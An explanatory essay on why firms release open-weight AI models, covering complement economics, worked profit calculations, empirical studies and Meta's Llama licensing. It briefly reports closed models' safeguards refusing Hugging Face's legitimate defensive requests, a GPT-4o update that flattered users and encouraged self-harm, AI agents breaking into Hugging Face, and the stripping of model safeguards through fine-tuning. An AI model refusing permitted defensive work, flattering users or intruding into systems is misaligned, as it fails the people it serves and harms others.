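# Why firms release open-weight AI models: complement economics and its consequences for safety

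## What it means to release a model's weights, and what a complement is

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Some developers keep a model closed, which means they hold the weights on their own computers and charge for use of the model through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests to it. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models, and OpenAI, which mainly sells access, released two in 2025. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, tracks 96 models, of which 51% are open in some form.

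Leading AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. RedMonk reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025 that firms often have no obvious way to recover the cost of open-weight models. One economic explanation for releasing them anyway is that a firm can profit from a free product by selling something else that people use alongside it. This matters for safety because nobody can undo a release, and firms that decide what to release based on what they sell may give little thought to the risk to everyone else.

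### What a downloader gets

A model's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data better. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the result as files that hold long arrays of numbers, billions of them for a large model. A separate program has to carry out the calculation they specify, but anyone who has the weights can usually write one without much trouble. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone with enough computing power can run it without dealing with Moonshot.

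Someone who buys access to a model sends every request to the seller's computers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, pay only for hardware and electricity, and keep sensitive data in-house. They can also hire any hosting company willing to run it. The developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company with an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, and that open-weight developers generally cannot do any of this.

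Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Some companies that sell access to a model offer fine-tuning too, but on their own computers and under their own terms. A developer who has the weights can adapt the model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes without asking permission. Safety researchers also benefit. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside groups study a model near the frontier, meaning close to the best available at the time.

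Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and a downloader can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo them. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers stripped these refusals from a model by removing just 3% of its weights. They also cite researchers who removed ChatGPT's safeguards for less than a dollar through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Closed models therefore have this weakness too, though OpenAI can change or shut down its service.

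Removing safeguards is not always harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to help with its defense, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to RedMonk.

Finally, a downloader can keep the model for good. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it. Hugging Face could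 take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could still use it and pass it on.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do while it holds the only copy: monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. After release, the host loses these powers over downloaded copies. A developer therefore has to judge the risk before release, including from modifications that nobody has tried yet.

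A model's size limits who can run and modify it, but only partly. Most users are unlikely to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the danger of malicious modification of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes hardware and expertise. However, one capable group can modify a model once and share the result with many people, and other developers can compress a model to run on cheaper machines.

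### Open weights, open source and the reach of a license

News reports and company announcements often call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer must publish three things:

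- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

An open-weight release needs to include only the weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, met it. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they had missing components, incompatible legal terms or both.

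The extra material mostly lets researchers study a model in more depth. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of an experiment on OLMo, in which researchers added new information to the training data and watched how the model memorized or forgot it. They could not have done this with the final weights alone.

Some critics consider even this definition too loose, because it lets developers describe certain training data without publishing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, because the data programs the network (Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*). The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that a strict rule would shut out fields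 such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data.

This dispute hardly matters for misuse. Someone who wants to run a model privately or strip its safeguards needs the weights and a program to run them, and an open-weight release supplies the weights, which are the hard part to get.

A model's license sets out what a downloader may legally do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% came with permissive open-source licenses, which allow almost any use. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden purposes. Such a policy can conflict with the license. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licenses that exclude any field of activity, so a developer who picks a standard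 open-source license and then forbids, say, weapons research is forbidding something the license allows.

Developers who want restrictions therefore write their own licenses, and the restrictions need not concern safety. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 contains no list of harmful uses and lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model, subject to the law. But a company that offers customers access to the model as a service must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that limit, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3, so this requirement protects its income. Very large products built on the model must display its name. Neither requirement applies to purely internal use.

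It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such terms. Open-source licenses normally rest on copyright. The owner allows copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them infringes. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably have no copyright under American law, because an automated process sets their values and they serve a function rather than express something a person wrote. A license might still count as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who made it, and someone who gets the files from a third party may not have agreed to anything. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms, even though people were openly violating them by using image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The law on copyright in weights was still unsettled in 2026.

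A license can still influence a large cloud company, which is identifiable, has lawyers and wants to protect its relationship with the developer. It has much less influence on an anonymous user who plans to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that license terms do not physically prevent misuse once the files are available. In practice, licenses therefore work better for dividing up the market than for preventing harm.

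### Substitutes, complements and Spolsky's argument

Two products are substitutes if people buy one instead of the other, as with beef and chicken. When beef gets more expensive, people buy more chicken. Two products are complements if people use them together, as with cars and gasoline. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises.

A free AI model can be a substitute for one company's product and a complement to another's. It threatens companies that sell access to closed models of similar quality, because it is a substitute for them. Companies that sell software built on models, or the chips that run them, benefit from the same free model because it complements their products.

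Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, applied this to business strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog, Joel on Software. He wanted to explain why large companies with a duty to their shareholders were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have for free. He argued that demand for a company's product rises as the product's complements get cheaper, so the company wants them to be as cheap as possible. Prices fall furthest when many sellers offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart, which economists call commodities. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

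Netscape, which made an early web browser, is one of Spolsky's examples. The company gave the browser away from 1994 because it planned to make money from server software, the programs that deliver web pages to browsers. More people with browsers meant more demand for servers. Netscape later published the browser's source code, and he argued that it hoped to get the same benefit while spending less on development.

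The example also shows the limits of such an explanation. Netscape's server business did poorly, even though the strategy was sound on paper. Spolsky admitted that Netscape's managers may have had no strategy and simply gone along with what their programmers wanted. An outsider can nearly always find some product that a free release might help to sell, but that does not prove the firm had it in mind. The explanation is more convincing if it also predicts what the firm keeps closed.

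Spolsky cautioned that buyers care about the total cost of a "free" product, including the time it takes to set it up and switch from another. A free model still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to run it, and the firms that supply these can charge for them.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a free complement can be worth. Suppose one company sells a model and another sells an application, neither has competitors, and buyers need both products. Producing another copy of either costs nothing, and the number of buyers is 100 minus the sum of the two prices.

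Call the price of the model *m* and the price of the application *a*. The application seller earns its price times the number of buyers:

*a* × (100 − *m* − *a*)

For any given *m*, this is largest when *a* = (100 − *m*) / 2. The model seller faces the same problem, so its best price is *m* = (100 − *a*) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 33.3. Each buyer then pays 66.7 in total, there are 33.3 buyers, and each company earns 33.3 × 33.3, or about 1,111.

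Now suppose the model becomes free, so *m* is zero. The application seller's best price is then 50, at which 50 people buy and the seller earns 2,500. It charges more than before and still sells more, because buyers now pay 50 in total instead of 66.7. Its earnings rise by 2,500 − 1,111, or about 1,389, so it would gain from training a model and giving it away if training costs less than that.

The 1,389 includes only the company's own income. If the free model also helped someone commit fraud or build a weapon, the figure would exclude the victims' losses, unless the law or concern for its reputation made the company bear some of them. Economists call such a loss an externality because it falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. The figure also excludes benefits to outsiders, including the saving to buyers.

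The release also has a drawback for the company, because its rivals can use the free model too. Suppose a second company uses it to launch an equally good application, and each company chooses how much to sell based on what the other sells. The price of the application settles at 33.3, with each company selling 33.3 units and earning about 1,111. The company that paid for the model earns what it did at the start, minus the cost of training, while the newcomer earns as much from its application without that cost.

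| Situation | Price of model | Price of application | Units sold | Application seller earns | Model seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each product | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free model, one application seller | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Free model, two application sellers | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 each | 0 |

If the two applications were identical and the companies competed by cutting prices, each would undercut the other until the price reached zero and neither earned anything.

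The company could also train a model, keep it closed and include it in its own application. In this example it would again charge 50 and earn 2,500, without giving a rival the model. So the calculation explains why an application seller wants a cheap model, but not why it would let everyone else have it. One possible reason is help from outside developers, which Spolsky thought Netscape was after. The company also has less to fear from sharing if rivals cannot easily copy what it sells, or if they too must buy it. The second condition applies to a chip maker, because a new application built on its free model still has to run on somebody's chips.

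## Economic models of the decision to release

Because a firm can use its own model without publishing it, release has to bring some further gain. It may raise the firm's profit on a complement, for instance because outside developers build things that bring in more customers. It may also pay off later, when outsiders improve the model and the firm uses what they learned. Against this, the firm loses sales of access, and it loses profit to rivals that build on the model. A firm that cares only about profit will release a model if:

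added profit on the complement + later gains from others' improvements > lost sales of access + profit lost to rivals

The rule leaves out the cost of training because the firm has already paid it. That cost matters earlier, when the firm decides whether to train a model.

The table applies the rule, with invented numbers, to two firms that have equally good models.

| Effect of release | Advertising firm | Seller of access |
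|---|---|---|
| Added profit on the complement | 40 | 5 |
| Later gains from others' improvements | 20 | 20 |
| Lost sales of access | 5 | 100 |
| Profit lost to rivals | 30 | 30 |
| Net gain to the firm | 25 | −105 |

The advertising firm releases its model and the seller of access does not. Most of the difference comes from lost sales of access, which cost the advertising firm 5 and the seller 100. But without the 40 that the complement brings in, the advertising firm would lose 15 by releasing.

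The rule applies to each model separately. If an older model earns little and would be of little help to rivals, a firm that sells access to its models may gain from releasing it while keeping its best model closed.

### Harms and benefits to everyone else

Now suppose that release would also cause other people harm worth 50, for example through fraud, and that the firm would bear 5% of this, or 2.5, through lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose too that other people would gain benefits worth 80, including cheaper software, new research and extra profits for rivals, none of which the firm can charge for. The advertising firm's net gain falls from 25 to 22.5, so it still releases its model. The seller of access would lose 107.5 instead of 105, so it still does not release its model.

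With these numbers, both firms happen to make the choice that is best overall. If the advertising firm releases its model, the total gain, including effects on others, is 25 + 80 − 50 = 55. If the seller of access releases its model, the total loss is 75. But the firms would make the same choices even if the effects on others were very different. If the harm were 200, the advertising firm would bear 10 of it and still gain 15 by releasing, despite a total loss of 95. Its release does more harm than good once the harm exceeds 105, but the firm would still release unless the harm exceeded 500.

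The seller of access can make the opposite mistake. If the benefits to others were 200 and the harm 50, release would bring an overall gain of 45, but the firm would keep the model closed because it collects none of the 200. Firms can therefore release too much or too little, so a firm's decision to release a model is weak evidence that the release was safe.

Making firms pay for more of the harm would change some of these choices, though not always for the better. If the advertising firm had to bear a quarter of a harm of 200, it would lose 25 by releasing the model, so it would not release it. If it had to bear all of a harm of 50, it would also not release the model, even though releasing it would have produced a net benefit of 55 for everyone combined.

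### Which models firms release

Firms do not publish these amounts, so economists try to infer them from what firms do. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared 86 language models by their scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test scored out of 100. A developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights for every 10 points by which the model outscored the best open-weight model of the time. This fits the rule, because customers will pay for access only if they cannot get something as good for free.

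For-profit developers were less likely than universities and nonprofits to release models. Among the for-profits, however, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to release a model of the same quality. All three have large businesses that a language model could improve, which also fits the rule. But with only three firms, the result may reflect their particular policies in those years. The data also predate DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese releases that followed it.

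It is harder to tell whether concern about danger also influenced these decisions. Once Habibi accounted for a model's lead over those that anyone can download, its capability score made almost no difference to whether it was released. The score should have mattered if developers had been holding back every model above some dangerous level of capability. But a careful developer might consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. Marginal risk also grows with a model's lead, so concern for safety or revenue would produce the same pattern. Risk is a weaker explanation for why the three large firms released more, since a model is equally dangerous whatever else its developer sells.

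Habibi also built a mathematical model of the choice. In it, a technology company owns some share of all the products that could use a language model. If it keeps its model closed, it collects fees from the owners of the other products, but only its own work improves the model. If it releases the model, it gives up the fees, but everyone who uses the model helps improve it. The company does best by releasing the model when its lead over the best open alternative is below some threshold, and by keeping it closed when the lead is larger.

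Simulations with this model suggest that medium-sized companies are the most willing to release. A small company has few products to improve, so it prefers the fees. A company that owns most of the products gains little from outsiders, because its own research already outweighs theirs. Habibi argues that even the largest technology firms own only a modest share of the possible uses of language models. Microsoft's patent applications on generating language, for example, covered only 12% of the technical categories found in all such applications. But Habibi chose the simulation values for illustration, and the data on the 86 models are not a test of the prediction about size.

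In the same economic model, a company slightly ahead of the open alternatives wants outside developers to be productive, because it will release its own AI model to them. A company far ahead competes with those developers and gains if they do badly. Habibi relates this to calls from large technology companies for limits on releasing advanced models. Such a company may sincerely believe that release is dangerous, but it would have a reason to ask for limits even if it didn't.

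Later gains require outsiders to do more work when a firm releases a model. Habibi tested this with LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers in February 2023. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of about 4,800 programmers working on unrelated software. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method. Habibi avoids a firm claim about cause because interest in language models was already growing fast and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks later. He also did not measure whether Meta profited from the extra work.

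### How much the later gains are worth

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate the later gains. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and measured adoption by the number of developers who built on each model each month, according to Hugging Face. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six ratings, which cover the weights, the license, information about the training data and design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model.

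Their adoption equation gives the value of a model to a developer as:

*Aq* + *βO* + *γqO* + *αp* + other factors

Here *q* is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, *O* is its openness and *p* is the price of using it. Jamison and Yu estimate that *A* is 11.1, *β* is 6.5, *γ* is −14.9 and *α* is −0.13. Developers therefore prefer models that are better and cheaper, and usually ones that are more open. Because *γ* is negative, openness attracts fewer extra developers as quality rises. The effect of openness is 6.5 − 14.9*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 0.43.

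Suppose a firm replaces a restrictive license with a standard open-source one, which raises that rating from 0.5 to 1. For the median model, with a quality of 0.17, the equation implies that the ratio of adopters to developers who choose none of the models in the study rises by about 39%. For the best model, with a quality of 0.575, the ratio falls by about 16%. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for the best models because they are too large for most developers to run themselves.

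They then ask whether this adoption could explain how open firms made their models. They estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the costs of openness, and that later benefits must cover the rest. Developers who build on a model produce data, fixes and ideas that the firm can use in its next model, which then attracts more developers. In their estimates, 100 extra developers are associated with an increase of 0.05 in the quality of the next model. This increase is large relative to a median of 0.17, but the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of successive models.

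The finding about costs is weaker than it looks. Jamison and Yu had no figures for what openness cost these firms or earned them. They assumed a value for the immediate benefit of each adopter, worked out which costs would best explain the firms' choices, and then estimated how much immediate and later benefit would justify those costs. This gave an immediate benefit of 0.03 per adopter, compared with the 2.5 they had assumed. When they fed the new value back in, the procedure became unstable. With other starting values, they still needed large later gains to explain the choices, but the size of those gains varied widely.

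The method also assumes that firms maximize profit. If a firm released its models out of conviction or to follow government policy, the calculation would count that motive as expected future profit. Every model in the sample has open weights, so the results mainly concern how generous firms were with licenses, data and documentation after deciding to publish.

Jamison and Yu found a clear immediate benefit only for Alibaba. Alibaba sells cloud computing, including paid hosting of its own open-weight models, so the finding is at least consistent with the complement account.

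### Theories of services, lock-in and leadership

The theoretical model in Matthew Leisten's *Open(?) AI* (2025) comes closest to the complement account. As Jamison and Yu describe it, the founder of an AI firm can either sell access to a closed model or give the model away and charge for a complementary service, such as hosting or a partnership with a large company. Giving the model away pays if the service is profitable enough and outside developers' applications create enough extra demand for the service. This second condition gives the firm a reason to share, which was missing from the example of the two monopolists.

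Some developers still charge fees when they become more open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) defines openness as any information, tools or rights that help a customer adapt a model. In its analysis, a developer licenses its model to a customer that adapts it for users, and a rival model arrives later. Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of what the developer discloses also helps the customer adapt the rival model. However, the longer the customer works with the first model, the more it saves by staying with it.

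The developer's best policy depends on how much the customer learns from experience:

- If the customer learns little, the developer cannot keep it for long, so it is fully open and charges a high fee in the meantime.
- If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, which makes it harder to switch.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer builds up experience, and it can then afford to disclose more again.

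Xu and colleagues use this result to show how a rule requiring full openness could backfire, which they call the "openness trap". Suppose a developer charges a low fee to keep its customer. The rule makes switching so easy that the developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee. The customer may then adapt the model less than before, even though adapting it has become easier. The trap occurs when this loss is greater than the later benefit of adapting the rival's model more easily. It can disappear if the customer's experience is equally useful with other models.

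The argument is not supported by data, and it holds only if a developer can charge a high fee while being fully open. That is plausible for a developer that licenses its model and publishes detailed documentation, but less so for one that publishes weights under a permissive license, because other hosts can then offer the same model for less.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares release to outsourcing, in which a leading firm leaves part of production to companies it does not own. Foster calls the motive "strategic market openness" and connects it with intense competition for global leadership in AI. On this view, a firm can gain influence over the companies that build on its model, which may be valuable even before it earns any money. Foster also expects those companies to benefit somewhat, since they can learn from the models and perhaps catch up. The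 account is qualitative, so it cannot show how large these effects are.

### Whether free models make AI cheap

A firm that wants to commoditize models needs a release to lower the price of using a good model and, as a result, lead people to use more of the firm's complement.

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analyzed OpenRouter's records from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1% of the market for this kind of access. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a word), against $1.86 for closed models. Competition among hosts explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.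 Five sources offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price.

Running a released model had therefore become much like supplying one of the commodities Spolsky described. Yet closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Quality explains only part of this gap. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025 they took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. In most of Nagle and Yue's calculations, open-weight models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper at the same measured ability but had less than 30% of the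 use.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching to open-weight models whenever they were both better and cheaper. This estimate depends on OpenRouter's users being typical and on test scores measuring what customers want. Customers may also pay for reliability, or for a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and some may not know about the alternatives. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, a summary for MIT's business school, Eastwood reports Nagle's view that switching is expensive at first because companies have built so much around the closed model they already use.

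Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Use of these models almost tripled, but total use grew nearly eightfold. The other 77% includes some closed models from other firms, and these are shares of tokens, not revenue. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that closed models handled the more valuable tasks while open-weight models handled large numbers of cheap ones. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that closed developers earn their money from the most valuable office work. Open-weight models could therefore take most of the use while closed developers keep much of the income.

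Release may also push down the price of closed models. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), closed developers cut their prices after each major open release. But prices were falling quickly anyway. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had dropped about a thousandfold by late 2025. The average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models.

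The evidence on how much lower prices increase the use of models is mixed. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts the price of a model by 10%, its use through that host rises by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase probably comes from users switching from other hosts, so total use would rise by less in the short run. Over a longer period, cheaper models may make new products possible. Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, after DeepSeek released R1, though many other things also increased demand for chips.

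Share prices suggest which firms investors expected to lose from open-weight releases. Nvidia's fell by 17% within days of R1 becoming prominent in January 2025, because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the largest falls were at Zhipu (35%) and MiniMax (17%), two Chinese developers that mainly sell models. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses in other fields, fell by about 1%. The difference is consistent with Taboga's conclusion that open weights move profit toward firms that own complements. This evidence is only suggestive, because other news was also affecting share prices on both occasions.

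Releasing a model thus seems to commoditize that model well, but the best closed models less so. That may be enough for an advertising firm or a chip maker, which needs good models to be cheap but does not need OpenAI or Anthropic to fail. A firm that releases a model mainly to hurt closed competitors has less reason to expect success.

### Other motives and how to tell them apart

A firm could release a model for several other reasons. Each would, in at least some cases, lead it to behave differently than the complement account predicts.

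A firm that is behind its competitors may release a model to catch up. It has few sales of access to lose, and a free model may attract developers who would not pay for it. If this is the motive, the firm should stop releasing its best models once it has caught up, whatever else it sells. The complement account predicts that it will keep releasing them unless access becomes an important source of income. The clearest test would be a firm that reached the frontier without changing its business. If the firm started selling access at the same time, the two explanations would be very hard to separate.

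Openness may also help firms recruit, since many researchers want others to see and use their work. But a detailed paper or a small research model would attract them almost as well as the weights of a large model. A firm that releases large models but publishes little about how it trained them probably has another purpose. If recruitment is the main reason, releases should become rarer when the firm stops hiring researchers, even if its complement is selling as well as before.

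Habibi's review of earlier research on open-source software mentions firms that want to display their technical skill. A good reputation may bring in investors and customers, and a firm can earn it without letting anyone build a business on the model. The license can therefore help distinguish this motive from the aim of selling a complement. A license that forbids commercial use still lets people admire and test a model, but it prevents most of the commercial products that would increase demand for a complement. Meta's first LLaMA license forbade commercial use, but the Llama 2 license allowed it.

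Another motive in Habibi's review is to set a standard. If developers design their tools around one firm's models, that firm can use the tools and influence what they build next. Under the complement account, a firm only wants models to be cheap, so if a competitor released a better free model, it could stop training its own and use the competitor's. A firm that wants to set the standard would have to keep training, because it gains only if people use its own model.

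Some managers may release models because they believe openness is good for the world. Their public statements are poor evidence of this, since a firm that expects to profit from release has good reason to say the same things. Releasing a model at a clear cost to the firm, such as one that customers were paying a lot to use, would be more convincing. Keeping to the policy after the firm's business changed would also be evidence of conviction.

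Governments can also encourage release, through funding or political pressure. If state policy is the cause, firms in the same country should behave alike even when they sell different things, and change course together when the policy changes, whereas if complements are the cause, firms with similar businesses should behave alike in different countries. Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax all publish weights, although Taboga finds that the last two have much weaker complementary businesses. This is some evidence for a national explanation, but these firms also compete with one another, so each may be releasing models because the others do.

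It is hard to tell whether concern about risk drives a firm's decision, because safety and profit can favor the same choice. A firm that sells access to a model and keeps it closed on safety grounds also protects its income, and an advertising firm that judges a model safe to release also benefits from that judgment. The most informative cases would be those in which safety and profit conflict, such as a firm holding back a profitable release because of what its tests found, or releasing a model after its own tests had found a serious danger.

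## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2025: free models from an advertising company

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, closely resembles the advertising firm in the example above. Advertising made up $131.9 billion of its apps' $133.0 billion revenue in 2023, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). Unlike OpenAI and Google, Meta sold no subscriptions to its AI, as Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* noted in July 2024. Meta released four generations of its Llama language models between 2023 and 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in letters, interviews and calls with investors, so his reasons can be compared with the release rule.

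### The first Llama, its leak and Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers, under a license that forbade commercial use. Within days, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta said it would keep sharing its research models anyway, according to Fortune (2023). In June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta seemed to have done little vetting and that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

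The leak made the model available to anyone who wanted to misuse it, but businesses still had no right to build on it. Meta gave them that right with Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 with partners including Spotify, LG and Qualcomm. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said he thought Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation from doubters, which could be true alongside Cornwall's: Meta had come late to AI and was trying to disrupt a field that others led.

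### The 700 million user limit

Llama 2 was free to use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate license, which Meta could refuse for any reason. The limit covered all products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not they used AI. Only users in the month before the model's release counted, so a start-up that grew past 700 million later could keep using that version. Meta kept the clause in later licenses, including the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the Llama 4 license.

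Robison wrote that Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat appeared to be over the limit. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) added Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Telegram, while Twitter was below the limit.

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted a share of the revenue if a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama, and was not trying to stop large companies from using it. Meta had by then made deals with nearly all the major cloud companies, though he did not know whether the income would be significant.

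This explains why the clause covers Microsoft and Amazon, but not why it covers Snapchat, which does not resell models. Meta could have limited the clause to companies that sell access, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3. The broader clause also lets Meta refuse Llama to a rival social network that wants a chatbot for its own app. In terms of the release rule, the clause reduces the profit Meta loses to rivals while leaving almost every other developer free to use the model.

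The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses had another term with a similar purpose, which barred anyone from using the models or their outputs to improve a competing language model. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, as Willison noted. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, too many for most developers to run cheaply, so much of its value lay in distillation, or training a smaller model on its outputs. Under the Llama 3.2 license, anyone who distributes a model made this way must begin its name with "Llama". This spreads Meta's brand and perhaps its technical standards.

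### Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, and called the largest version the first open-source model at the frontier. In a letter published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that the release was good for developers, for Meta and for the world.

He wrote that giving Llama away would not reduce Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. In the release rule, this means that lost sales of access are close to zero. This is the easiest of his reasons to check, and Meta's accounts support it. But it only shows that Meta loses little by releasing the models, and the company still needs to gain something from doing so.

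Zuckerberg also expected competition to stay so intense that releasing any one model would not give rivals a large advantage, which would limit the profit Meta lost to them. He had told investors in February 2024 that other open models would be available anyway, and that turning a model into a product still took a lot of work. Meta also had data and product features that rivals could not get by downloading Llama. He told Patel that Meta releases low-level infrastructure but not, for example, the code for Instagram. Meta therefore kept closed the things that were close to its sources of revenue, as the complement account predicts.

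The most personal part of the letter concerns Apple, whose phones run Meta's apps. Zuckerberg complained that Apple charged developers fees, imposed arbitrary rules and blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He told Patel that the blocked features bothered him more than the fees. He did not want a few companies with closed models to gain the same power over what Meta could build.

This alone is a reason to train a model but not to publish it, since Meta would have been just as independent of OpenAI if it had kept Llama to itself. Zuckerberg argued in the letter that Llama would stay competitive only if many other companies built tools for it and adapted chips to it, which they would not do for a model that only Meta used. His argument from independence therefore depends on the later gains from other companies' improvements.

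Zuckerberg's main example of such gains was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centers. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers produced the equipment in larger volumes, and prices fell. He said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped for similar savings with Llama, and in January 2025 he told investors that as more people used it, chip makers and software platforms would be more likely to optimize for it, making it cheaper to run, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*.

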